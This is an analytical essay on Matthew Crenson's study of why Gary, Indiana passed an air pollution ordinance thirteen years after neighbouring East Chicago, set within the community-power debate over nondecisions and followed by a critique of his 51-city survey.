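# Crenson's comparison of air pollution politics in Gary and East Chicago, and its use for detecting issues that never arise

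## What is a nondecision, and why is it hard to study?

In his 1971 book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities made dirty air a political issue years after others did, and why some never did. He compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, then tested his findings against interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Most research on politics starts from an event, such as a vote or a new law, and works back to its causes. Crenson wanted to explain why some cities had no such event.

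Many of Crenson's colleagues thought nobody could study nondecisions in a reasoned way. Their doubts came from a long argument about who holds power in American cities.

### Counting wins in New Haven

In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter published a study of Atlanta, which he disguised as "Regional City". He concluded that a small group of men controlled the city's policy and suppressed public discussion of anything they had not approved. Three years later, in *The Power Elite*, C. Wright Mills made a similar claim about the whole country and added that when such people fail to act, it often matters more than the decisions they make.

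Hunter relied on reputation for power, which is how much influence informed local people attribute to somebody, whether or not that person ever uses it. Reputations can mislead. Raymond Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, recalls that Delbert Miller used the same method in Seattle and identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a right-to-work law (a ban on compulsory union membership), which Miller considered the most important issue of the period, but they were afraid to support it publicly, and it lost.

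Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained in 1958 that neither Hunter nor Mills had examined specific cases. Steven Lukes (2005) describes Dahl's proposed test in *Power*. To show that a ruling elite exists, a researcher must first say exactly who belongs to it. The researcher must then collect a fair sample of key decisions in which the elite disagreed with other groups, and show that the elite regularly got its way.

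Dahl applied this thinking to New Haven, Connecticut, and reported the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). He looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision he recorded whose proposals were adopted, whose failed, and who vetoed other people's proposals. He counted each of these as a success or a defeat for the person involved, and considered the people with the largest share of all the successes the most influential.

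The method is attractive because open conflict reveals what the losing side would otherwise have done. Dahl had defined power, roughly, as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The second half of that definition is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the suspected cause, which nobody can observe directly. But if A and B disagree in public and A wins, B has already announced what B would have done. Nelson Polsby, Dahl's ally in the debate, therefore considered direct conflict the closest thing to an experimental test of power.

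In New Haven, different people prevailed on different issues. Public officials, not the economic elite, made the major explicit decisions. The elite was also less unified than Hunter suggested: by Dahl's criteria the city had 231 "Social Notables" and 238 "Economic Notables", and only 24 people belonged to both groups. Dahl concluded that power was dispersed, a view called pluralism. He also thought that politicians watched the next election so closely that almost any dissatisfied group would find somebody to speak for it. Stone and Whelan, in *Through A Glass Darkly*, argue that Dahl left largely unexamined his assumption that the outcomes of decisions indicate who has power.

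### The second face of power

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz challenged that assumption in a 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power". They were not trying to defend Hunter; as Stone (2006) observes, they offered a third approach, neither elitist nor pluralist. They agreed that A exercises power by beating B in a decision, but argued that A also does so by building up values and institutional practices that confine public debate to matters harmless to A. If A succeeds, B never gets to raise the questions that A might lose, so a researcher who counts wins and losses will see only the disputes that entered public debate.

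This drew on the work of E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that every form of political organization favours some kinds of conflict and suppresses others, because organization is itself "the mobilization of bias". For example, if a town by custom settles everything unanimously, divisive subjects are hard to bring up. Even if the custom began as a courtesy, it helps whoever is content with things as they are.

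*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) takes an example from Springdale, the name the sociologists Vidich and Bensman gave to a town they studied. The school administrators there had basic grievances. Knowing that rural values dominated the town, that it made decisions by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves, they kept quiet. Because nobody had ruled against them, a list of Springdale's decisions would not include the episode.

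Success rates can mislead in the other direction too. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a President who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes. Every bill passes, but the President is giving way to Congress. They took the point from Carl Friedrich, who called it the "rule of anticipated reactions".

How much of this Dahl had missed is debatable. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, notes that *Who Governs?* contains six working measures of influence and that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of them. Dahl had written about control of the agenda as early as 1953, and his New Haven book contains a good deal about issues that never surfaced. Baldwin's defence of Dahl as a theorist seems fair, but it does less to support the method of tallying successes and defeats, which cannot count a proposal that nobody made.

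### Issues, nonissues and nondecisions

Authors in this debate used its terms differently, and some of their disagreements come from that. The definitions below suit Crenson's problem.

An *issue* is a problem that people in a city or an organization publicly raise as something to be decided. The *agenda* is the set of problems that decision-makers are actively considering. Citizens can raise an issue for years before it reaches the agenda.

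A *nonissue* is a real problem that people in one place do not raise, although people in comparable places do. For example, suppose two apartment blocks of the same age have the same damp in the stairwells. If tenants in one block bring it up at every residents' meeting and tenants in the other never mention it, the damp is a nonissue in the second block. This definition leaves open why those tenants are silent. They may be afraid, or they may have worse things to worry about. Michael Parenti, whom Wolfinger quotes, preferred to include the cause, defining a nonissue as a widely felt deprivation that the deprived lacked the ability to turn into a confrontation. His definition requires a researcher to prove powerlessness before calling anything a nonissue, so it is more practical to find the silences first and argue about their causes afterwards.

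A *nondecision* is a process that keeps a demand from coming up for decision, whether somebody acts to stop it or merely fails to act. Suppose the chairman of a residents' meeting always leaves complaints for the last five minutes and always runs out of time, so a request to repair the stairwell never comes to a vote. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished this from deciding not to act. A council that debates a smoke ordinance and rejects it has made a decision. Their 1970 book *Power and Poverty* describes several points at which opponents can stop a demand. They can suppress it before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, or block it before it reaches the people who decide. If all that fails, they can still undermine it when officials carry out the decision.

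*Anticipated reactions* are adjustments people make because of how they expect a powerful party to respond, without any threat from that party. A tenant whose lease expires in the spring says nothing about the damp, because she expects the landlord to prefer tenants who do not complain. The landlord may not know about the damp, and she may be wrong about what he prefers. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for such mistakes in a footnote on "misanticipated" reactions, where somebody grudgingly conforms to a wish that the other party never had, or fears a penalty that the other party never meant to impose. An outside observer would see the same silence whether or not the tenant was right about him. Crenson's account of Gary depends on anticipated reactions, with a steel company in the landlord's place.

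### What the pluralists replied

Polsby objected in 1963 that for every event that occurs, an infinite number of others do not, which makes it hard to decide which nonevents deserve a political explanation. New Haven in the 1950s, for example, did not ban dogs, dig a subway or secede from Connecticut.

Polsby considered two ways of choosing which absences to study. A researcher could look for outcomes that a significant number of people in the city wanted and did not get. He found this acceptable, and added that the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of capturing such outcomes insofar as people explicitly pursued them. Alternatively, the researcher could draw up a list without reference to what the residents wanted or did, which Polsby called "wholly unsatisfactory". An outsider who decides which absences are important brings in a view of what politics ought to be about, which is likely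 to prejudice the results. For example, a believer in public ownership could study any city with a private electricity company and conclude that somebody had suppressed the question of municipal electricity.

He was equally suspicious of "real" interests. If an analyst can assign an interest to a class and then accuse members who disagree of false consciousness, no evidence about their behaviour could prove the analyst wrong.

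However, the method Polsby recommended would miss some nonevents that are significant by his own standard. The Springdale administrators, for example, wanted something but did not pursue it. Their disappointment meets his standard, but his method would have detected it only if they had acted.

Wolfinger argued in 1971 that nondecisions are hard to identify even when a researcher chooses which absences to study from a theory of people's interests and rational behaviour, rather than by taste. Such a theory predicts what people will do if left to themselves, for instance that families living beside a smoky mill will demand cleaner air. If the families make no such demand, either somebody's power held them back or the theory was wrong about them, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

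The second possibility is plausible. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that staying out of collective action can be rational because one person's effort is so unlikely to bring that person any benefit. A resident who hated the smoke and feared nobody could still decide not to join a campaign against it.

Wolfinger also thought that the concept had become too broad. *Power and Poverty* defined a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a "latent or manifest challenge" to the decision-maker's values or interests. This seemed to him to cover every case in which a decision-maker wins. In their fieldwork in Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had classed both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. The criticism is serious, because if both count as nondecisions, it is hard to think of an appointment that would not.

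He also drew the opposite lesson from their Springdale example. The same town study describes a citizens' club that used to press the village board for action. When enough people backed a measure, the board gave in because its members feared a rival slate at the next election, so in this case the officials were anticipating the citizens' reactions. Wolfinger noted in his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* that even Frederick Frey, whom Lukes counts among the defenders of Bachrach and Baratz, seemed to accept that their research procedures were unsatisfactory.

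### Whether a thing that is hard to prove can still be there

Bachrach and Baratz had partly anticipated this problem. In 1963 they conceded that a nondecision cannot be observed directly, but they held that an observer can detect a latent issue and the values and procedures that weigh against it. The observer could then study how those values and procedures affect the issue. By 1970 they had also conceded that an observer who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree, in which case no nondecision can have taken place.

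Lukes, in a book first published in 1974, thinks this concedes too much. People who can imagine no alternative to their situation may have no grievances for an observer to find, and he regards preventing grievances as the most insidious use of power.

He replies that Polsby and Wolfinger infer a claim about the world from a difficulty of method. It may be hard, or even impossible, to show that somebody exercised power in a given case, but it does not follow that nobody did.

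This is logically correct, but it gives the critic of pluralism little help. It leaves hidden power possible without providing an example of it, and failing to rule power out is not evidence that anyone used it. Lukes accepted that whoever alleges such power must justify a claim about what people would otherwise have done and identify the mechanism that stopped them. He thought Crenson had provided a good example of how to approach that task.

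### A neighbour where it did happen

Polsby's infinity of nonevents comes from looking at one city at a time. Within a single city, a missing subway and a missing smoke ordinance are both just things that did not occur. The missing ordinance stands out from the missing subway when we compare the city with one that has similar people, similar industry and equally dirty air, but whose residents did make an issue of the smoke. Gary's inaction in the 1950s stands out in this way because neighboring East Chicago had already acted to clear its air in 1949, while Gary did not do so until 1962.

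Crenson used a matched comparison, which examines cases that are alike in every relevant way except the suspected cause. This method narrows the list of nonevents to those that comparable people elsewhere have turned into events. It also depends much less on an outside observer's choice of issues, because the residents of an actual city have shown by their behaviour that the issue was worth raising. Others were considering the idea at the time. A footnote by Wolfinger mentions Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparative analysis might identify the nonevents of a particular locality.

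The observer's values still have some influence. Crenson acknowledged that his choice of air pollution as a subject rested on an opinion about the value of human life. Few people would dispute that opinion, but a researcher studying a more contentious subject could not rely so easily on such broad agreement.

Wolfinger's problem is harder to solve than Polsby's. A second city helps because researchers can use a record of what people did there instead of relying on a theory of what people would do. This makes the objection that the theory was simply wrong less plausible. But two neighbouring cities can differ in many ways besides the presence of a powerful company, and any of those differences might explain the silence.

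## How did Crenson compare Gary with East Chicago, and what did he find?

The study began at the University of Chicago, where Crenson wrote a 1969 dissertation called "Non-issues in city politics, the case of air pollution", part of which went into the book. By then Americans had come to see pollution as one of the country's main worries, although their cities had long been dirty.

Crenson first tested whether some cities acted later than others because their air was cleaner or because their residents were less inclined to complain. Lukes reports that Crenson found neither the level of pollution nor the social characteristics of the population could fully account for the differences between cities, though both may have had some effect. To find out what else was involved, Crenson looked closely at two cities where pollution and population could explain very little.

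### Two cities, thirteen years apart

Gary and East Chicago are close together at the southern end of Lake Michigan, in northern Lake County, Indiana. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, the area was among the most polluted districts of the Chicago metropolitan area in the 1960s. Crenson treated the two cities as equally polluted and their populations as similar. Both made steel and had the same state government. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, and Gary passed one in 1962.

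Gary's delay is hard to explain by ignorance. In October 1948, a layer of warm air trapped the fumes from two plants over the mill town of Donora, Pennsylvania, for several days. Twenty people died, and more than 6,000 of the town's 14,000 residents had trouble breathing. Both plants belonged to U.S. Steel, the company that dominated Gary. East Chicago passed its ordinance the following year. Donora may not have prompted it, but people in Gary had at least as much reason as people in East Chicago to pay attention to the disaster.

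Supporters of smoke control also had arguments that did not depend on health. *Air Pollution Control*, a 1950 report from the American Society of Planning Officials, lists lower property values among the costs of pollution and points out that smoke is wasted fuel. By then the smoke control bureau of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had turned the point about fuel into a slogan: "Save Money — Don't Throw Smoke Away." The county contains Pittsburgh, the best-known steel centre in the country at the time, so a local economy built on steel did not by itself keep smoke control out of politics.

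The cities acted in 1949 and 1962, but those dates are not when anyone first raised the issue for decision, which is the moment of emergence. Lukes does not say who first raised it in either city, or when. In Gary it must have been before 1962, since his account includes several years of failed attempts. The thirteen-year gap therefore covers a period when people in Gary did not raise the issue and a later period when they raised it and failed. These periods need different explanations, because a reason for not raising the issue does not explain why the later attempts failed.

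We also do not know how long East Chicago argued before it acted. If its residents had been demanding cleaner air since the 1930s, the issue would have arisen there more than thirteen years before it did in Gary. If somebody proposed the ordinance in 1948 and Gary's activists started in 1950, the two cities would have raised the issue at nearly the same time but differed greatly in what happened next.

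### One company and one party

Crenson stressed two differences between the cities. Gary had one dominant company and a strong party organization, while East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organization.

U.S. Steel was Gary's largest employer and had also founded the city. Neither the mill nor the city existed before 1906. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, describes how the company took over a stretch of shore used by two hunting clubs for Chicago magnates and built the world's largest steel mill there, along with a city for the workers. The company's chairman, Elbert Gary, chose the site. U.S. Steel's engineers filled in part of the lake and altered the Grand Calumet River so much that the public waterway became, in effect, company property. Between 1906 and 1908 they also built a waterworks for a planned population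 of 200,000, and the city did not need a second one until the mid-1960s.

Crenson's best-known claim about U.S. Steel is that its "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep the dirty air issue from emerging. The claim is plausible if it refers to acts concerning air pollution. It would be odd as a description of the company's whole relationship with Gary, because U.S. Steel had earned its reputation by building the city, and residents knew how much depended on the mill without being told or threatened.

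In East Chicago, no single company had that position, which might have made an ordinance easier to pass. Officials who offended one steel company would still have had the others, and the companies might have disagreed about smoke control. A city with several large employers may also be less inclined to see any one of them as the source of its prosperity.

Lukes does not say what East Chicago's companies did in 1949 or what the ordinance contained. If the companies opposed it and lost, East Chicago had the kind of open conflict that Dahl knew how to study, and the comparison suggests that a city with several steel companies could beat them, while a city with only one would not even challenge it. If they supported it, perhaps because they thought the costs were small, the cities may have differed mainly in what their companies wanted, and the number of companies might have had little to do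 with the outcome. Crenson's explanation fits the first possibility better.

The party organization could have mattered for a different reason. A traditional American party machine kept its supporters loyal with benefits it could give to particular people, such as jobs or contracts. Clean air is a collective good that everyone in the city gets, including people who voted for the other side, so a party leader cannot use it to reward a loyal precinct captain. Crenson argued that this made clean air unattractive to such leaders. Industry also bears much of the cost of controlling pollution, which gives it a much stronger reason to resist than any one supporter has to help.

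So the smoke could have stayed off Gary's agenda even if U.S. Steel had not minded an ordinance, because party leaders who saw nothing in it for themselves might have spent their time on other things. Lukes lists the party as one of the two differences between the cities, but his account of what happened in Gary is nearly all about the company. Because the cities differed in both ways, we can't tell from comparing them which difference was responsible, or whether it took both. Crenson needed more cities to find out, which is one reason his interviews in 51 cities are important.

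### Why nobody raised it

Crenson's account of Gary has three stages. In the first, which Lukes says lasted a long time, the company's reputation kept people from raising the issue of air pollution at all.

The explanation relies on anticipated reactions. People in Gary believed that U.S. Steel was powerful and that the city owed its prosperity to the company. They expected it to object to smoke control, which would cost it money, so anyone who considered proposing an ordinance had good reason to drop the idea. Since nobody proposed anything, the company never had to respond.

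Crenson could observe that Gary had no air pollution ordinance while East Chicago did, and that U.S. Steel had not publicly opposed one. He could also ask informed people how powerful they thought the company was. But he had to infer that the company's reputation for power caused the silence in Gary. That inference is correct only if some people there would have raised the issue had they expected a different response from U.S. Steel.

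Some people may have kept quiet for other reasons. Greer quotes a mayor of Youngstown, Ohio, another steel town, who said of the mills' discharges into the local river, "I don't care what kind of treatment they have." He was happy as long as the river brought the barges to the mills. If a mayor with this attitude proposed no pollution controls, he would be following his own preference rather than anticipating anyone's reaction.

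Crenson also thought that local institutions and leaders could influence what people choose to care about, so that vague discontent never turns into a demand. A resident might dislike the soot on her washing for twenty years without thinking that the city council could do anything about it. With anticipated reactions, by contrast, she knows what she wants but decides that asking for it is unwise. Both would produce the same silence, but they call for different evidence. If a researcher asked people whether they had ever held back a proposal, some might remember doing so, but they couldn't remember holding back a demand that had never occurred to them.

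The best available example of somebody in Gary holding back comes from a later dispute about water. Greer found that water pollution had never been a public issue in Gary until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967, although the mill had discharged waste into the Grand Calumet at no charge from the start. In 1965 Hatcher's predecessor, Martin Katz, testified at a federal conference on the pollution of Lake Michigan and did not mention the mill's discharges. Even under Hatcher, who had promised a water pollution ordinance, the city took no substantive action, partly because officials had what Greer calls a "tacit fear" of getting into a controversy with U.S. Steel.

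The officials mostly feared that the company might leave. This is an anticipated reaction, but it only required them to expect U.S. Steel to consider its costs, not to be vindictive. Greer thought they had some basis for this, because the price of pollution equipment often influenced decisions about closing older mills. If officials thought similarly about smoke in the 1950s, the company could have deterred them without wanting to intimidate anybody.

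However, fear was only one of the reasons Greer gives for the inaction on water. Hatcher did not control the city council in his first term, or the Board of Health for his first three years. His senior aides gave water pollution a low priority, officials knew little about the state of the river, and there was no significant local pressure to act. Any one of these could have held up an ordinance. If researchers had seen only the inaction and the company's reputation, they might have blamed the inaction entirely on fear.

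Gary's silence about air pollution is in one respect harder to explain than its silence about water pollution. Most of the mill's discharges flowed away from Gary's own water supply and towards Chicago's, so residents could reasonably have been less interested in a problem that mostly reached somebody else. But the effects of air pollution, as Greer points out, are greatest in the immediate vicinity, and Gary's residents were breathing the smoke themselves. Indifference is therefore a weaker explanation for the years before anyone raised the issue of air, though we can't tell from this whether fear of U.S. Steel, the habits of the local party or something else kept residents quiet.

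### Why the early attempts failed

Some people in Gary eventually began to press for an ordinance, but they failed for several years. U.S. Steel's conduct was much less dramatic than Lukes suggests when he writes that the company "thwarted" these attempts.

The activists could not get the company to take a clear position for or against an ordinance. One of them later told Crenson that when they approached its executives, the executives would nod, deplore the dirty air and "pat you on the head". "If only there had been a fight," the activist said, "then something might have been accomplished!"

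The sympathy of U.S. Steel's executives gave Gary's activists nothing to answer or bargain over. Open opposition could have helped the activists more, because a company that opposes an ordinance has to give reasons, which its opponents can answer. If it says the equipment is too expensive, they can ask how expensive, and if it says the deadline is too short, they can offer a longer one. A public dispute also gives newspapers something to report and forces politicians to choose a side.

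U.S. Steel's sympathy could delay officials in Gary only because of how people there already saw the company. If the owner of a small laundry with a smoky chimney told the council that air pollution was terrible, the council would take this as support, or at least as permission, and carry on. If Gary's officials responded to similar words from U.S. Steel by waiting, they must have thought they needed something more definite from the company before they could act.

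The activist's recollection is valuable because it shows that someone in Gary wanted cleaner air during this period and was trying to raise the issue. It is also direct evidence of how the executives behaved, at least as the activist remembered it.

The activist's account is weaker evidence about why the attempts failed. The activist was looking back on a long and frustrating campaign, and people who lose often overestimate the obstacle they remember best. The campaign may also have been small or badly organized, or the party may have had no use for it. And if there had been a fight, the activists might have lost. U.S. Steel could have threatened to cut jobs, and the council could have voted the ordinance down. The activists could have used a clear defeat to rally support, or it might have ended the matter for another ten years.

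We also cannot tell from the nodding what the executives intended. They may have realized that sympathy would delay an ordinance more effectively than opposition, or they may have had no strong view, or lacked the authority to commit the company to anything. Crenson's argument works in all of these cases because it concerns the effects of the company's inaction. He thought that what U.S. Steel did not do probably mattered more to the fate of the issue than what it did. Such inaction counts as a nondecision if it kept the demand from coming up for decision.

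Dahl's tally of successes and defeats would have missed any influence U.S. Steel had on air pollution in these years. He could have recorded a failure for the activists, but no success for the company, because it vetoed nothing. Yet a participant considered the company's behaviour decisive.

### How Gary got its ordinance

Gary's long delay ended largely because the state or federal government, which depended much less on one steel mill, might step in. Lukes mentions this only in passing, but it is one of the more informative facts in the case, because U.S. Steel still dominated the city and so its position there cannot explain the change.

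This fits Crenson's explanation fairly well. If officials had kept quiet to avoid responsibility for a quarrel with U.S. Steel, an outside threat of regulation would have let them avoid the blame. They could tell the company that regulation was coming anyway and that it would be better off with rules written in Gary, and the company might even have agreed. But the same fact also fits the explanation that the city's politicians had not cared much about smoke until somebody else threatened to take over regulating it. East Chicago, by contrast, had passed its ordinance thirteen years earlier.

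In Crenson's final stage, U.S. Steel influenced the ordinance's contents without taking any action on it. The people who wrote the rules had some idea of what the company would accept, and they wrote them accordingly. Crenson thought this contradicted the pluralist principle that political power belongs to political actors, because the company had hardly taken part in the debate and had still, in his view, affected its result.

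This is the hardest of the three stages to establish. A researcher can check whether the company stayed out of the debate by reading the minutes of meetings and interviewing the people who attended. But to show that the company influenced the text, the researcher has to infer what the drafters would have written if they had not been thinking of U.S. Steel. An ordinance that suits a steel company may have been written by people who were trying to please it, or by people who asked engineers what a steel mill could manage and wrote that into the ordinance.

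An early draft would help to tell these apart. If the drafters had started with a strict limit on emissions from steel furnaces and then removed it because one of them said the company would never accept it, that would be good evidence of an anticipated reaction. Comparing the ordinance with East Chicago's could also help, since East Chicago was regulating steelmakers too. If both cities had adopted much the same rules, it would be hard to argue that U.S. Steel's special position in Gary had shaped them. Lukes says that Crenson documents his case with "convincing detail", but he does not describe the provisions of either ordinance, so his summary does little to help readers judge this part of the case.

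Lukes also makes the company sound more passive than Crenson does. He writes that U.S. Steel achieved all this without acting or entering the political arena, but in the passage he quotes, Crenson says that the company "seldom intervened directly" in the deliberations of Gary's air pollution policymakers. Presumably, then, it did intervene once or twice, and the drafters could have learned a good deal about what it wanted from a single well-timed comment. They would then have been relying on what the company had told them as well as on its reputation.

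## Did the pattern hold in other American cities?

To separate the effects of a powerful company and a strong party, Crenson needed cities with other combinations, such as a powerful industry and a weak party. He used a survey of 51 cities to test the explanations he had worked out in Indiana.

### The survey

The National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organization at the University of Chicago, carried out the interviews. Two sociologists, Peter Rossi and Robert Crain, enabled Crenson to get the data, and he wrote in his preface that Crain's role in collecting it was far more important than his own. According to *Policy Responsiveness and Fiscal Strain in 51 American Communities* (1984), a manual for later users of the survey, NORC interviewed 612 informants in 1967, 12 in each city.

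Clark (2008), in *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making*, describes an archived version of what is almost certainly the same survey, although he does not mention Crenson. The survey covered cities of between 50,000 and 750,000 people in 22 states. Clark counts eight informants per city, perhaps because the archive kept only some of the interviews. The informants included the mayor, the chairmen of the Democratic and Republican parties, a labour leader, a newspaper editor or publisher, and the presidents of the Chamber of Commerce and the largest bank. They answered questions about air pollution control, urban renewal, mayoral elections, race relations, health, education, economic development and anti-poverty programmes.

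These people were in a good position to know what local politicians argued about. They probably knew less about what residents complained of at home, and none of the positions Clark lists belongs to someone who represents people living beside a mill. The survey could therefore show fairly well whether air pollution had become an issue in a city, but where it had not, the survey couldn't show whether residents had a grievance they kept to themselves.

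To compare cities, a researcher has to combine several people's answers into one number for each city. Clark's archive includes composite indexes of this kind. A simple one might count how many of the eight informants said that air pollution had come up in local politics. With so few informants, each answer would affect the score heavily. If a banker forgot the issue and said no, the city's score would drop from six to five.

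Lukes summarizes Crenson's findings but does not say how Crenson scored the prominence of an issue or industry's reputation for power, or which pollution measurements he used. He also gives the direction of each relationship but not its size. That omission is serious because a pattern across 51 cities can be real and still explain very little of the variation between them. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. With 51 cases, it has to be about 0.28 in either direction to pass the usual test for ruling out chance, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. Crenson's patterns may have been much stronger, but Lukes's summary supports claims only about their direction.

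### Smoke and the people who breathe it

The sample included the steel cities of Pittsburgh and Birmingham, Alabama, as well as St. Petersburg, Florida, a resort with many retired people. If nobody in St. Petersburg talked about factory smoke, the obvious reason would be that the city had little of it. Silence counts as a nonissue only where the problem is real, so Crenson had to account for how dirty each city's air was before he could attribute silence to anything else.

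Crenson concluded that pollution and the social make-up of the population could not fully explain the differences between cities. This is a modest claim, because it would be true even if pollution were the most important cause, as long as something else mattered too.

Cutter (1981), in *Community Concern for Pollution*, found that measured pollution influenced how concerned people were about it. She studied 22 communities in the Chicago area and compared attitudes among different social groups and at different levels of pollution. She needed both social and environmental measures to predict people's concern.

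Cutter and Crenson can both be right, because Cutter studied how people felt about pollution and Crenson studied whether it had become a subject of local politics. People in a dirty city may worry more about pollution than people in a clean one, as Cutter found, and still have nobody who will take the matter to the council.

Cutter's result helps Crenson's argument in one way. If concern generally rises with pollution, then a very dirty city where nobody raises the subject probably contains many worried people, and their silence needs explaining. Cutter also found high levels of concern among minorities and the poor, whereas earlier research had associated it with the white suburban middle class. This makes it harder to explain an industrial city's silence by saying that factory workers do not care about clean air.

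However, Cutter published in 1981, after pollution had been a national worry for more than a decade. Residents of a steel town in 1955 had heard far less about what smoke did to their lungs, so their concern may not have followed the level of pollution as closely.

### Industry's reputation and industry's silence

Crenson's main result was that air pollution tended to fare badly as a political issue in cities where industry had a reputation for power, as his account of anticipated reactions in Gary would predict.

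Crenson also found that the issue was less likely to do well where industry said nothing about dirty air. This is more surprising, since one might expect industry's opposition to hurt a smoke ordinance more than its silence. But it fits the recollection of the Gary activist who wished that U.S. Steel had put up a fight.

The pattern is also easy to explain the other way round, because companies seldom make statements about subjects that nobody has raised. If a council is debating a smoke ordinance, reporters will ask the steel company for comment, and it will probably have to take a position. We would therefore find silent companies in cities without an issue even if their silence had no effect. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether the company's silence or the lack of interest came first in each city.

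Reputation has a similar problem. Suppose a newspaper editor has lived for 20 years in a city where the mill pollutes the air and nobody does anything about it. When an interviewer asks him how powerful industry is, he may well say "very" and cite the smoke. In that case the absence of the issue has produced the reputation, so the correlation is not evidence that reputation keeps issues down.

This can also work against Crenson's finding. In a city where the factories openly fought an ordinance and won, the editor would also call them powerful, but air pollution would be a prominent issue. Cities like that would weaken the pattern Crenson found, so his result may understate the effect of reputation in some places and overstate it in others.

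One way to reduce the problem would be to measure industry's reputation only on subjects other than air pollution. NORC's informants also answered questions about urban renewal and mayoral elections, and the state of the air has less influence on an editor's view of who decides those matters. If cities where industry was reputed to be powerful on those subjects also tended to neglect air pollution, the editor's reasoning about the smoke could not easily explain the pattern.

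Another difficulty is that industry usually has a reputation for power where many people depend on it for work. Those people may keep quiet to protect their jobs from an ordinance, whatever they think of industry's political influence, and the survey would show the same result.

The cities also differed in ways that had little to do with their factories. Nine of the 51 were in California, including Pasadena, Long Beach and Santa Monica in Los Angeles County. Smog there came largely from cars, and by 1967 it was notorious. If informants in those nine cities described air pollution as a major issue and did not consider local industry especially powerful, their answers could account for a good part of the correlation between industry's reputed power and inattention to pollution, even if fear of industry had not kept people in steel towns from raising the issue.

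State government may also matter. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two heavily industrial states and finds that New Jersey built much stronger controls after the Second World War, although Ohio had been a pioneer. Crenson's sample of 51 cities in 22 states included cities from both. Cities in the same state share its laws and agencies, so the sample provides somewhat less evidence than 51 unrelated cases would.

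### Why clean air has weak friends and strong enemies

Part of Crenson's explanation for these results was that everyone in a city shares the benefits of clean air, while a few industrial companies bear most of the costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a smoke ordinance would cost a mill $2 million a year and be worth $50 a year to each of the city's 100,000 residents. The residents would gain $5 million in total, leaving the city $3 million better off. But no resident has a reason to put more than $50 worth of effort into a campaign, and each would get the cleaner air anyway if the neighbours did the work. The mill could spend well over $1 million a year resisting the ordinance and still save money.

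The argument explains why pollution control is difficult, but it applies to every city with a mill, so it cannot explain why East Chicago acted 13 years before Gary. For that, Crenson needed factors that varied between cities and could offset the imbalance or make it worse. This is why industry's reputation and the strength of the political parties are so important to his account.

The argument also assumes that residents bear little of the cost. But a mill may respond to pollution rules by employing fewer people, and the city has to pay inspectors out of a budget that may not cover its basic services. A resident who considers these costs may decide that $50 worth of cleaner air is a bad bargain. People outside steel towns make similar calculations. *Why Is Air Pollution Not A Political Issue?*, a survey in Delhi, identifies sensitivity to costs as one of two main reasons why people in that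 very polluted city seldom treat the air as a political matter.

### When a strong party helps

Crenson found that strong, influential party organizations generally held the pollution issue back. He would have expected this, since party leaders could not use clean air to reward their supporters.

But where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Lukes explains that the party would seek to "purchase industrial influence". He does not describe how this would work, but he most likely means that the party would use the issue to bargain for a powerful company's support, which could help it win elections or pass other measures. The party could let the issue of a smoke ordinance grow, then offer the company a milder law or a later deadline in return for its support.

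This works only for a strong party, because a company has no reason to bargain with a party leader who cannot control how his own councilmen vote. Where industry has little influence to offer, even a strong party gains nothing by taking up the issue, so the party goes back to dealing in jobs and contracts.

If this reading is right, a strong party is more likely to get air pollution onto the political agenda than to reduce it. A party that raises the issue in order to trade it for other concessions needs people to talk about smoke, but it also has a motive to settle for a weak ordinance.

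A simple equation makes it easier to see what the pattern implies for Gary:

prominence of the issue = a − bR − cP + dRP

Here R is 1 in a city where industry has a reputation for power and 0 elsewhere, P is 1 in a city with a strong party and 0 elsewhere, and a, b, c and d are positive. A strong party lowers the issue's prominence by c where industry has no such reputation, and changes it by d − c where industry does. Crenson found that a strong party raised the issue's prominence in the latter cities, so d must be larger than c.

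Gary had both a powerful company and a strong party. According to this pattern, the party should have made air pollution a more prominent issue than it would otherwise have been. This counts against the idea that the party machine kept smoke off Gary's agenda, which the comparison with East Chicago had left open. If Gary followed the pattern, the company's reputation must have reduced attention to the issue more than the party increased it.

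The same equation makes Gary a less convenient example for Crenson. Industry's reputation for power changes the issue's prominence by −b in cities with a weak party and by −b + d in cities with a strong one, where it is less harmful. So the survey implies that this reputation should harm the issue most in cities with powerful industry and weak parties, and Gary was not one of them. Lukes does not say whether −b + d was still below zero. If it was not, a powerful industry made no difference to the issue in strong-party cities, or even helped it, and Gary would be an exception to the pattern.

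The finding about parties also rests on fewer cities than the other findings do. Dividing 51 cities by industry's reputation and by party strength produces four groups of about 13 cities each, if they divide evenly. Showing that parties have opposite effects in the two kinds of city means comparing a correlation based on about 25 cities with another based on about 26. The correlations would have to be roughly −0.3 and 0.3 for their difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and misclassifying a few cities could create or remove such a difference. The explanation about buying influence is ingenious, but Crenson may have thought of it after seeing the result, and it would be more convincing if somebody found the same pattern in a new set of cities.

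### Issues that drive other issues away

NORC's informants talked about several subjects, so Crenson could also check whether attention to one went with neglect of another. He found that where people were concerned with business and industrial development, they tended to ignore dirty air. By promoting one item on the agenda, he wrote, civic activists "may succeed in driving other issues away". He also argued that a city that takes up one issue involving collective benefits is more likely to take up others.

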